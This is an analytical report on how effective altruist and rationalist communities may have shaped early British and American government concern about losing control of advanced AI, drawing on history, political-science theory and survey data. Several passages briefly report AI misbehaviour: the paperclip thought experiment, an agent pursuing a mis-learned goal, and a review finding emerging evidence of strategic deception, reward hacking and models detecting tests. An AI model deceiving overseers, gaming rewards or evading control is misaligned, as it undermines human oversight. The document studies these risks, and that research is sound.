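# Effective altruist and rationalist communities and early government concern about losing control of AI

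## The communities, the fear of losing control, and the question

Effective altruism (EA), which began in Oxford around 2009, is a movement whose followers use evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. The rationalist community is a looser network that grew up around a few blogs about clear thinking, and the two overlap heavily. Most of their members, donors and research institutes are in the United States and the United Kingdom, and people in both communities have long warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control. In 2023 the governments of both countries were among the first to address that danger officially. This raises the question of whether, and how far, the communities' warnings led the governments to act. The answer depends on who these people are, what they fear and what the two governments did.

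### How each community came to AI

Effective altruism started with charity. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) explains that the idea was to treat ethics like a maths problem and ask which causes save the most lives per dollar. A sister organisation, 80,000 Hours, soon applied the same thinking to careers. When the two needed a shared legal entity in 2011, their organisers put a list of names to a vote. "Centre for Effective Altruism" won, and the movement took its name from the organisation. Oxford was only one of the movement's sources. *Some Early History of Effective Altruism* (Anthis, 2022) describes at least four separate but overlapping communities that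 converged between 2008 and 2012. The American side included GiveWell, a charity evaluator that two former hedge fund employees, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, founded in 2007.

The rationalist community grew out of earlier work on AI. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. By MIRI's account, Yudkowsky realised within about three years that aligning such an AI with human values would be a problem. The institute turned most of its research to that problem, but progress was slow, and Yudkowsky found the people on his mailing list maddeningly bad at reasoning. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he decided to teach the thinking skills he believed AI safety research required, so that he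 could find and train researchers. From November 2006 he wrote for Overcoming Bias, a group blog whose other main contributor was the economist Robin Hanson. *A brief history of LessWrong* (Bloom, 2019) summarises the blog's theme as how to bring one's beliefs closer to reality despite overconfidence and wishful thinking. In 2009 Yudkowsky's posts were used to start a new site, LessWrong. By about 2013 much of the core group had drifted off the site, partly into a growing in-person community in the San Francisco Bay Area.

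The man who built the rationalist community already feared AI, and he built it at least in part to recruit people to help address the danger. So if most rationalists fear AI, that is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be that careful reasoners tend to arrive at that fear.

Effective altruists came to this concern later, and many never did. Malaria and farm animals are still the main causes for a good number of them. Those who did were led to it by longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a leading moral priority. Suppose a trillion people could live in the centuries ahead if humanity survives. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save a million lives in expectation (the size of the benefit times its probability), which is more than almost any charity can offer. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, had argued along these lines in 2003.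 The obvious weakness is that nobody can measure either the number of future people or the reduction in risk. In *EA Safety* (2026), the blogger Rao makes a broader criticism, that people in this tradition are practised at putting numbers on their uncertainty within a model but much less comfortable doubting the model itself.

Funding followed in 2016. By then GiveWell had given rise to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker that mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Karnofsky, who led it, had published a sceptical assessment of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012. In May 2016, he announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI risk would be a major priority that year. He defined the technology as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial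 revolution. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he argued for spending on the problem using the grant-maker's usual criteria: it was extremely important, few people worked on it, and progress looked reasonably possible. That September, he listed both AI risk and the EA community in Open Philanthropy's *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*. His views on the two changed at roughly the same time, and it is hard for an outsider to tell which change influenced the other.

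### The early institutes

The academic home of the subject was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005. In its early years FHI worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement, according to Sandberg (2024) in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's history that he calls neither unbiased nor complete. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on threats to humanity's survival, and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014. By then FHI had hired technical AI safety researchers and held its first conference on AI, in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded company DeepMind gave a talk. FHI was therefore interested in AI well before it received Open Philanthropy's two large grants, £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018.

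FHI was also tangled up with its neighbours from the start. Sandberg counts the launch of Overcoming Bias among its outreach work, and its administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became the founding executive director of the equivalent centre in Cambridge. The main early institutes were these:

| Founded | Institute | Home |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Berkeley, California (today) |
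| 2005 | Future of Humanity Institute | University of Oxford, until it closed in April 2024 |
| 2012 | Centre for Effective Altruism | Oxford |
| 2012 | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | University of Cambridge |
| 2012 | Center for Applied Rationality | Berkeley |
| 2016 | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | University of Cambridge |
| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI | University of California, Berkeley |
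| 2017 | Governance of AI Program, since 2021 the independent Centre for the Governance of AI | Oxford |

### What loss of control means

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop them. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* retells the standard illustration, in which the owners of a paperclip factory give a very capable AI the goal of making as many paperclips as it can, and it converts first the Earth and then ever larger parts of the universe into paperclips. Nobody expects that particular disaster, but the story illustrates how an AI could be dangerous without malice, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach after somebody has switched the machine off.

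A small experiment shows how a system can acquire the wrong goal. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large international group of experts, cites this case and describes three conditions that would have to hold before such an error became a catastrophe. The system would need the ability to undermine human control and a tendency to use that ability, and people would have to deploy it somewhere that gave it the opportunity.

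Other worries about AI differ in kind from loss of control. In misuse, a person directs the system to cause harm, for instance through a cyberattack, and the system complies. A biased system treats some groups worse than others, as when a lending model turns down sound applicants from one neighbourhood, but its owner can still withdraw it. Job loss can follow from AI that works exactly as intended. The international report also separates these risks. It puts labour markets under systemic risks and, as the trade magazine Computer Weekly notes, treats loss of control as a kind of malfunction, separate from malicious use. The categories do overlap a little. Somebody could deliberately instruct an AI to escape human control, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also allows for a gradual version, in which AI systems accumulate economic and political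 influence until people are no longer in control.

Officials have no agreed definition of loss of control. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared existing definitions and found that they differ even on whether the loss is permanent. Under a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Congress, a system would qualify merely by operating beyond its intended scope. Stix and her colleagues instead propose a scale that runs from "deviation" (some harm, fairly easy to contain) through "bounded" loss of control (great damage, containable at great cost) to "strict" loss of control, which ends in human extinction. The fear associated with EA and rationalist writers is at the severe end of this scale.

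The fear of losing control of AI is older than the effective altruist and rationalist communities. The international report traces it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, founding figures of computing who wrote decades earlier. Some experts think human extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Experiments have only somewhat narrowed this disagreement. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review that scored existing studies for validity, found emerging support for strategic deception and for reward hacking, where a model scores well through a loophole without doing the task. It judged the evidence on situational awareness, such as a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, to be highly contested, whereas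 the international report treats that ability as something leading models now show regularly. The Singapore document calls the assessment of loss-of-control risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

That was the position in 2026, but the governments acted in 2023, before much of this laboratory work existed. They must have relied heavily on argument and on the judgement of people they trusted, which is why it matters who those people were.

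### Members, other researchers and company leaders

Public argument about AI policy tends to group together everyone who has sounded alarmed. Even membership of effective altruism is hard to establish. *Some quick notes on effective altruism* reports that about half of the participants at a 2019 meeting of the movement's leaders said they did not identify as effective altruists. Rao sets aside the question of membership and describes a single "EA formation" that includes philanthropy, rationalism, AI safety and parts of the AI industry. This is a fair description of a milieu, but it can't explain government action, because it counts anyone who worries about AI in roughly the right vocabulary as a member. Any action prompted by such worries would then be attributed to the formation by definition. The narrower term *safety communities* is more useful. It means effective altruists and rationalists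 who work on or fund AI safety, together with their institutes.

Many AI safety researchers do not belong to these communities. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a leading AI textbook, has voiced concerns much like Bostrom's, but his reputation comes from his work in computer science. Researchers outside the communities can still have contact with them, as Russell did when he gave the keynote address at a conference that FHI hosted in Oxford in 2013.

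Sam Altman of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Dario Amodei of its rival Anthropic have both warned loudly about AI, but they also have businesses to run, so their warnings may serve a commercial purpose as well as express a conviction. Scribner (2026) notes in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that neither Amodei nor his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has identified as an effective altruist. Scribner adds that *Time* found deep EA ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders, and that Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Many effective altruists have gone to work for these firms, and Williams (2026) objects to this closeness in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*. So when a minister becomes alarmed after meeting a chief executive, only the details of the case can show whether the safety communities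 had nothing to do with it or had persuaded the executive ten years earlier.

### What the governments did, and what needs explaining

In 2023 Britain set up a publicly funded taskforce on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at the time). It also hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park in November, and turned the taskforce into an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangers. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed a declaration at Bletchley that mentioned both deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control. In the United States, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on 30 October that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The order listed evading human control among the dangers such models might pose. The administration announced an American safety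 institute two days later.

Both countries clearly showed *early attention*, meaning that before the end of 2023 the government named loss of control in an official document or paid for a body to study it. Every government that endorsed the Bletchley declaration technically met this low standard, so a government's own documents and spending are better evidence of its priorities than its endorsement of a text that Britain had drafted.

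Without the safety communities, the two governments might have done little or nothing about loss of control before 2024. Members of these communities certainly had contact with government. Sandberg names eight people from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) who were invited to present to the UK Parliament, and mentions junior researchers on secondment in government. FHI's closing statement says, with some pride, that AI companies and government agencies now pursue topics that once barely survived in a philosophy department. But an invitation to speak shows only that somebody was willing to listen, which does not establish that the government acted because of what it heard.

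The communities may instead have merely accompanied the governments' concern. Leading AI companies also have their offices in London and San Francisco, and strong universities and a large technology industry could have led philosophers and ministers to worry independently. The timing partly supports this view, since the communities had been making much the same case for well over a decade, and that alone cannot explain a sudden move in 2023. According to MIRI's own history, the success of ChatGPT set off a much wider discussion of extinction risk that year. A third reading is that governments would have reacted to ChatGPT anyway, but the communities had papers and candidates ready and so shaped the reaction, leading officials to test frontier models for dangerous abilities when they might have concentrated on bias or jobs. Each reading can be partly true, and the mix may differ between London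 and Washington.

The answer matters most to other governments. If British and American officials each weighed the evidence independently and became alarmed, a government in Berlin or Tokyo has two separate judgements to learn from. If both heard the same case from the same circle of friends and grantees, it has something closer to one judgement, and less reason to share the fear. The fear could be correct in either case. Officials in the Trump administration now attack effective altruism by name while dismissing the danger, but an argument is not false because a small, well-funded group was the first to press it, and the group may simply have noticed the danger early. Its influence would reduce how much the two governments' concern counts as evidence beyond the arguments and experiments themselves, which anyone can examine.

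## Theory and interviews: how a small group of experts can move a government

Political scientists studied how small groups of experts influence governments well before AI became a political subject. Haas (1992) set out the account that most later work uses in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of *International Organization*. It describes an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts with a claim to advise governments on a problem. Members share values that give them a reason to act, a view of what causes the problem, standards for judging what counts as knowledge, and a policy project. They can come from any discipline.

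Haas's account starts with officials who must decide what to do about something whose consequences they can't estimate, such as a chemical that may be thinning the ozone layer. They follow habit until a crisis or shock, and then look for somebody who can explain the problem. The experts describe causes and likely effects, which helps officials work out what their country's interests are in the first place. They also dismiss some options as unworkable, which leaves ministers with fewer to choose from. If some of the experts then take posts in the administration, their influence can outlast the shock. Experts can also cause the shock themselves, when one of their reports reaches the news.

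Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, applied the idea of epistemic communities to nuclear arms control. Leaders had no nuclear war to learn from, so their expectations of one depended on theories and models, which an American epistemic community supplied. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, recount how technical and social scientists who opposed anti-missile defences agreed on concrete goals, built links to American officials and Soviet scientists, and helped lay the groundwork for the 1972 treaty limiting such defences. This is a close precedent for the AI safety communities, because the experts were concentrated in one country and warned of a catastrophe that had never happened. But their warnings concerned weapons that already existed, whereas in 2023 nobody could point to an AI system capable of escaping human control.

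Haas also allowed that leaders may already want a policy and call in experts to justify it, and perhaps to share the blame later. Even then, the experts may push the policy in a direction the leaders did not intend. His theory is about experts' influence and does not address whether their advice is correct.

### The conditions for influence

Experts often fail to persuade anybody. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, condensed earlier findings on when they succeed, and Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, drew five conditions from her summary:

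- The issue is uncertain and politically salient.
- The experts have access to decision-makers and understand them.
- There is "policy field coherence", meaning respected numbers, a technical subject and goals that fit existing institutional norms.
- The experts step in at an early or technocratic phase.
- They are credible, and their coalition is more cohesive than its competitors.

Belfield, who worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thought all five conditions broadly favoured the "AI community". By this he meant nearly everyone who works on AI or campaigns about it, including the 3,000 Google employees who signed a letter against a military contract in 2018. The safety communities are a much smaller group and meet them less evenly.

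Advanced AI had been an uncertain issue for decades, but it became salient only after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The communities then drew more attention to it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months, which drew more than 30,000 signatures. Cross doubts that uncertainty matters as much as Haas believed, since governments face it nearly all the time. She argues that a group may need to establish itself before a crisis to be heard during one. The safety communities had done so, with institutes and a literature going back to the early 2000s.

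The evidence of access is thinner so far and consists mostly of invitations to speak in Parliament and some junior secondments. David Toke and Ronald Krebs, two critics whom Cross discusses, complain that scholars too readily assume that experts can reach decision-makers. Krebs adds that leaders may take expert advice on technical details but seldom on the basic questions of international politics.

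The theory fits worst on policy field coherence. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) credits the AI safety community's success partly to structured evaluations that give officials numbers, such as those of the UK AI Safety Institute. This is a plausible explanation of later success, but it can't explain why the institute was founded, because its evaluations came afterward. Before 2023, researchers on bias and error in existing systems had better numbers, and those are the examples Belfield himself gives. If governments had been persuaded mainly by respected data, they would have listened to those researchers first. The safety communities could instead offer ideas that fit existing practice. Officials already understood testing a product for dangers, and *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* also mentions practical steps such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its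 weaknesses.

The timing suited them much better, because few governments had settled views on frontier AI in early 2023. Testing models for dangerous abilities is also a highly technocratic area of policy. Belfield had expected the opportunity for influence to shrink as the terms of debate became fixed and the subject became more political. He had also expected technical breakthroughs to keep posing new problems, and he named language models as an example almost three years before ChatGPT.

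The remaining factors are credibility and cohesion. Cross gives cohesion the most weight and traces it to shared training, frequent meetings, professional norms and a common culture. The safety communities clearly have a common culture, but they agree less on substance. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts, found the field more divided than outsiders may suppose. Cross would not see this as fatal to cohesion, because she thinks strong social ties can hold a group together despite disagreements.

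A deeper division is between people who worry about present harms from AI and those who worry about long-term ones. Stix and Maas warned in 2021 that officials might come to treat a divided field as a set of interest groups. They cite nanotechnology, where a public quarrel between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley in 2003 became a caricature of the whole subject. AI experts were still divided in 2023, yet two governments acted. Belfield's version of the condition may explain why, since it requires only that a coalition be more cohesive than its rivals. Jacob Metcalf, a researcher at the institute Data & Society and a sharp critic of the safety communities, said in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) that his own side lacked their money, attention and coherence and was "not speaking with one voice".

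Credibility is the communities' weaker point. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building an intellectual world outside the universities, safety researchers avoided academia's problems but may have lost some of its strengths. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, offers slight evidence of that loss. In a pilot sample of ten papers on aligning AI with human values, none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. The sample is very small, and Navaie coded it alone. Still, the result helps explain why people making this case valued a famous computer scientist's signature so highly.

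Overall, the safety communities meet these conditions fairly well, particularly those on timing and cohesion. But this is weak evidence that they persuaded anyone. The conditions come largely from single case studies, many of them about experts who succeeded, and they describe when persuasion is likely, not whether it happened. Scientists at the leading AI companies would also meet most of the conditions.

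### How the community sustains itself

Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that the overlapping groups around effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community". To understand how this community develops and sustains itself, they examined four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions.

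These activities reinforce one another. The paper opens with an imagined student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and follows online debates about AI. The student then chooses a career in reducing AI risk, takes a job building language models, and spends free evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. As more people follow this path, the community gains members in technology companies, universities and policy organisations. Ahmed and colleagues see this spread as the main guarantee that the community's ideas will keep reaching public debate.

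Money draws in people from outside the community. Ahmed told Hendrix that the team chose the subject in 2022, when the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was giving heavily to these causes. Some grants paid for computer science professors to take a term off teaching, and Ahmed says the recipients treated the money as just another grant and didn't ask about the ideas behind it. The fund collapsed with Bankman-Fried's exchange, but the community carried on. Ahmed also reports forum posts that advised people not to mention a project's connection to effective altruism. If people commonly follow this advice, any count of members in government will be too low. The practice also makes the theory of community influence harder to refute, because its supporters can always tell a sceptic who finds no connection that somebody hid it.

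This research describes the people and arguments available to governments, but it can't show that a government acted differently because of them. Showing that would require tracing a decision from the officials' side. Ahmed and colleagues also leave out parallel communities, so readers can't tell whether AI ethics researchers recruit, fund and reinforce one another in similar ways. They use "epistemic community" more loosely than Haas did, to mean a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. A group can meet that definition even if nobody outside it recognises its expertise, but a government adviser needs that recognition.

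### What people in policy said

For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (2021), Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people between late 2019 and 2020, all of whom worked on policy for AI or biotechnology. Some were civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, and others came from companies and civil society. They started with trusted contacts and asked them for further names. The interviews lasted thirty to eighty minutes and covered the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years, how well existing institutions could handle them, what stood in the way, and what part democratic processes should play.

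Interviewees working on different technologies thought governments were unprepared for a catastrophe, and several expected governments to act only after a disaster. Some blamed rivalry between states, while others blamed a shortage of time, and one compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs. Several put more hope in scientists, standards bodies and funders than in governments.

Yet interviewees also believed that individuals could make a difference, above all by acting early and choosing the right words. One said that it is rarely possible to change much once political positions have settled. One interviewee thought the language of catastrophe frightened senior leaders and would strike officials as "too far out", and suggested "tail end risk mitigation" as a phrase closer to what they already knew. Another hoped that in three to five years it would be possible to mention existential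 risk to a general without looking like a "doomsday prepper".

One interviewee, who worked to influence legislators, persuaded a senior aide to a member of Congress that some catastrophic risks deserved more attention. The member did not much care about the issue or understand it. With the interviewee's help, the aide made a small change to the wording of a directive, and a significant sum went to related ethics research. This is close to what Haas described, though it involved a single official and no crisis.

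However, the story comes from the person who did the persuading, and people are not always good judges of their own influence. It also concerns research funding, which is very different from founding a government institute. Nathan and Hyams say that 16 interviews cannot support general claims about policymaking, and their method of finding interviewees may have favoured people already interested in catastrophe. The study is perhaps most useful as a record of the period before ChatGPT, since it suggests that senior officials still found talk of catastrophe outlandish in 2020.

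### Rival explanations

Six other explanations, in which the safety communities played little or no part, could account for governments' early attention. Each leads to different expectations about when governments acted, who was involved and which countries moved first.

| Main cause | Timing | Personnel | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety communities | Officials adopt proposals that members were already circulating, some from before ChatGPT | Members and grantees advise, draft and take posts before the decision | Early action where members are many, even without a leading AI company |
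| Nearby AI companies | Concern grows with the companies and their models | Company staff and lobbyists dominate the meetings | The United States and Britain, but also China and any country that gains a leading company |
| The shock of ChatGPT | Little before November 2022, then a rush | Ordinary officials, with no one outside group prominent | Many governments at about the same time |
| Warnings from company leaders and eminent scientists | Action within weeks of a warning or a meeting | Those who gave the warnings become advisers or chairs | Wherever they live or visit, including Canada |
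| Leaders' political motives | Action follows elections, summits and changes of leader | Political aides decide, and experts arrive afterwards | Wherever a leader wants an international stage |
| The English language | A slow spread as officials read the debate | Officials who follow it without belonging to any group | Ireland, Canada, Australia and New Zealand about as early as Britain |
| Strong universities | A gradual rise as research accumulates | Professors with no ties to the communities | Canada, Switzerland and Germany among the first |

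Language and universities can't explain a sudden move in 2023 on their own, since neither had changed. ChatGPT explains the timing much better, but it was available in most countries, so it doesn't explain why two governments in particular took up concerns about losing control of AI. ChatGPT and the communities' influence are also not entirely competing explanations, since in Haas's theory a shock leads officials to look for experts.

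Other explanations for government concern also overlap. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that Open Philanthropy had funded, published a one-sentence warning about the risk of extinction from AI. Eminent scientists and the heads of leading AI companies signed it. That September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the warning in a speech to the European Parliament, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note in *AI going rogue?*. Her speech could be evidence that the scientists, the executives or the safety communities influenced her. She would probably not have quoted the warning if only effective altruists had signed it.

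The companies are even harder to separate from the communities. Ahmed told Hendrix that some governments set the global pace on AI because the companies and researchers happen to be in their countries. Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in these movements and is now a fierce critic, claimed in the same conversation that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew directly out of them. If Torres is even partly right, the communities gained some of their influence through the companies, so an analyst who excludes the companies' effect will also exclude some of the communities' effect. The companies can also influence the communities, since people who worry about AI move to London and San Francisco to be near the laboratories.

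This clustering is the main difficulty in comparing countries. In a hypothetical group of twenty countries, two have large safety communities, leading AI companies and outstanding universities, and the other eighteen have none of the three. Only the first two act early. Each possible cause then matches the outcome perfectly, and adding fifty more countries like the eighteen would not help show which of them mattered.

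Haas and his fellow contributors tried to isolate experts' influence by comparing one country over time, and by comparing countries where such experts were active with countries where they were not. For AI, those comparisons are informative only where the possible causes vary separately, as when a country has many community members but no leading AI company, or when a new government takes office and the communities do not change. Cross recommends interviews and process tracing, which means reconstructing a decision to see which causes were present at each step. For Britain and the United States, that requires finding out who proposed a summit, a reporting rule or a testing institute, and whether they did so before or after the politicians had made up their minds.

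## Where the members, researchers and money are

Comparing countries requires a measure of the size of each one's AI safety community. Nobody keeps a register of members, and no survey covers only the people who work on or fund AI safety. The best substitute is the EA Survey, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities runs every year or two. It covers effective altruists of every kind, including those who take little interest in AI.

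### Effective altruists by country

The latest EA Survey opened in December 2024 and drew 2,078 respondents. Elsey and Moss, in *EA Survey 2024*, report that 34.4% of them lived in the United States and 13.5% in the United Kingdom, followed by Germany (7.0%), the Netherlands (5.8%), Canada (4.8%) and Australia (3.9%). About 7%, or some 145 people, lived in low- and middle-income countries, which have more than six billion inhabitants. About half of those respondents lived in Brazil, India, China or the Philippines.

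The United States and Britain had the most effective altruists well before their governments took up AI. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 39% of respondents lived in the United States and 14% in Britain. Between 85% and 91% of respondents who had joined in the movement's earliest years lived in one of these two countries, while at least half of those who joined in 2017 or later lived elsewhere. Newcomers are rarely in a position to advise a minister, so the geographic spread of people who could have influenced a government in 2023 was probably closer to that of the early members.

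The survey relies on volunteers rather than a random sample. *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* (Sleegers and Moss, 2024) invited anyone who broadly identified with effective altruism or had any involvement with it, "however loosely". It asked readers to share a link, and the Centre for Effective Altruism offered a $1,000 prize for one respondent to give to charity. In an earlier round, 29% of respondents came through the movement's main web forum, 21% through the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and 12% through links shared by other respondents. Committed members are more likely to see such invitations and act on them, and the answers can't be weighted to correct for this because nobody knows the movement's true make-up. The results are therefore a fair guide to where active members live, but a poor basis for estimating how many there are.

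London had the most respondents (6.7%, roughly 140 people), ahead of the San Francisco Bay Area (5.7%), Washington (3.8%) and New York (3.3%). Most respondents lived outside the main hubs. Washington's share has risen since the early surveys. Elsey and Moss suggest this may be because more members now work on policy.

Among British respondents, 41% placed themselves in the highest category of engagement, compared with 24% of Americans and 28% of other Europeans. Oxford, where 72% did so, accounts for part of the difference, but the British share is still higher than the American one without it. The United States had about 715 respondents to Britain's 280, but only about 170 to Britain's 115 in the highest category.

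Just over 34% of respondents in Britain came from another country, compared with 12% of those in the United States. Jobs are one likely reason. In 2020, more than 28% of respondents in Britain had worked for an effective altruist organisation at some point, and many of those organisations were based there. The institutes therefore seem to have enlarged the British community, though a large community can also help to create institutes.

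### Adjusting for population

The United States has about five times as many people as Britain, so raw shares say little about how common effective altruists are. Density, the number of members relative to population, corrects for this. The American share of 34.4% corresponds to about 715 of the 2,078 respondents. Dividing 715 by a population of 340 million gives 2.1 respondents per million people. The same calculation for seven countries, with rounded 2024 populations, gives these results:

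| Country | Share of respondents | Population (millions) | Respondents per million | Density relative to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34.4% | 340 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| United Kingdom | 13.5% | 69 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| Germany | 7.0% | 84 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Netherlands | 5.8% | 18 | 6.7 | 3.2 |
| Canada | 4.8% | 41 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Australia | 3.9% | 27 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Estonia | 1.9% | 1.4 | 28 | 13 |

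Britain has about twice the American density of community members, but the Netherlands has a much higher density than Britain, and Estonia's is far higher than either. This fits poorly with a simple theory that governments became worried first where the communities were densest.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. The random error in a count is roughly its square root, which is about 17 people in 280 (6%) for Britain and 6 in 39 (16%) for Estonia. In very small countries the figures are almost meaningless. Iceland has some 400,000 inhabitants, so one respondent would put it above the United States and two would put it above Britain. If neither answered the next survey, its density would fall to zero. Replying to a reader who had asked for density figures, Moss said that many countries go from the top ten one year to no respondents the next. He also objected to leaving small countries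 out, since some of them consistently do well.

Chance can't explain Estonia's lead, or probably the Dutch one, but differences in response rates might explain some of the gap. Only 22% of American respondents and 26% of British ones belonged to a local group, compared with 40% to 80% in many other countries. An energetic organiser in a small country can get nearly every member to fill in the survey. For the Netherlands and Britain to have the same true density of members, Dutch members would have to be about 65% more likely than British ones to respond, which is plausible. Estonian members would have to be about seven times as likely to respond as British members, which is much harder to believe.

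Conference attendance provides a rough check. In the discussion of OscarD's *Number of EAs per capita by country* (2024), an earlier attempt at the same calculation, James Herbert posted attendance figures for that year's effective altruism conference in London. They show 675 people from Britain, 95 from Germany (1.1 per million) and 61 from the Netherlands (3.4 per million). Neither Germany nor the Netherlands hosted the conference, so the Dutch lead over Germany looks real. Britain did host it, so the figures can't show whether the Netherlands is ahead of Britain.

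OscarD had expected English-speaking countries to dominate and was surprised that much of northern and western Europe had similar densities of effective altruists. Herbert then found that, among the richer OECD countries, the English-speaking ones averaged 4.0 effective altruists per million people and the others 3.0. Another commenter found that income per person predicted most of the variation between countries. By that measure, Britain, Estonia, Israel and New Zealand had more effective altruists than their wealth would suggest, and the United States had fewer. These are quick calculations by forum users, based on the 2022 survey, which listed only countries above a minimum number of respondents. Still, they suggest that the American community is less exceptional than its size implies.

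### Rationalists

There are fewer good figures for rationalists. The most recent results in LessWrong's *Surveys* are for 2024, when 279 people took part, down from 3,083 in 2016. About 49% of those who gave a country lived in the United States, 6.9% in Britain, 6.6% in Canada, 5.8% in Germany and 4.4% in France.

The British share amounts to 19 people. Adjusted for population, that puts the density of rationalists in Britain at about 70% of the American figure, whereas effective altruists are more concentrated in Britain than in America. But *2022 Survey Results* put the British share at 10.8%, or 20 of 186 people, which would make the two countries about equal. The share fell to about 6% in 2023. With so few answers, we can conclude only that there is no sign that rationalists are as concentrated in Britain as effective altruists are. If the communities influenced the British government,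 the influence more likely came from effective altruists.

Only nine of the 2024 respondents worked for a government. LessWrong's readers are mostly programmers and students, so their number indicates little about how many people could take a proposal to an official.

### Researchers and organisations

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the AI safety field had about 1,100 full-time staff in September 2025, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and similar work. The same analyst's estimate for 2022, the year before the two governments acted, was about 400 worldwide. The journalist Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, reckoned that the people working on safety in the AI companies might all fit on one transatlantic flight.

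The 2025 analysis lists staff by organisation and has no column for countries. Assigning everyone to the country of their organisation's head office gives at least a minimum for Britain:

| Organisation based in Britain | Estimated staff on AI safety, 2025 |
|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | 75 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 40 |
| Google DeepMind | 40 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 25 |
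| Apollo Research | 19 |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | 15 |

Together, these six have 214 people, almost a fifth of the world total, not counting any smaller British groups. Most of the other large organisations on the list are American, including Anthropic (40 people), the testing organisation METR (31) and the research company Goodfire (29). China, France, Switzerland and Canada each have a few small or medium-sized ones.

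More than a third of the British total works at the government's own AI Security Institute, so using the 2025 figure to explain why Britain founded the institute would count a result as part of the cause. Without the institute, the British organisations in the table have 139 staff, including those at Apollo Research, which was founded only in 2023. The 50 people listed at the European Union's AI Office should likewise not be counted as a cause of that office's creation.

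The list also includes organisations outside the safety communities, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute in London and the AI Now Institute in New York, which concentrate on present-day harms. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre commented that perhaps a quarter of its 25 people work on the risks of very advanced AI. The list also undercounts in places. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley said that the center had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed, and that many academics and Chinese groups were missing. The analyst used an AI search tool to help find organisations, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. This method works best for groups that describe their work in English as AI safety, so it favours the communities' own network.

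Counting publications avoids this bias because it includes anybody who writes on the subject. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University found that authors in the United States contributed to 21% of AI safety papers between 2019 and 2024, compared with 12% for China, 5% for Germany and 4% for Britain. Among highly cited papers, Britain is ahead of Germany by 6% to 5%.

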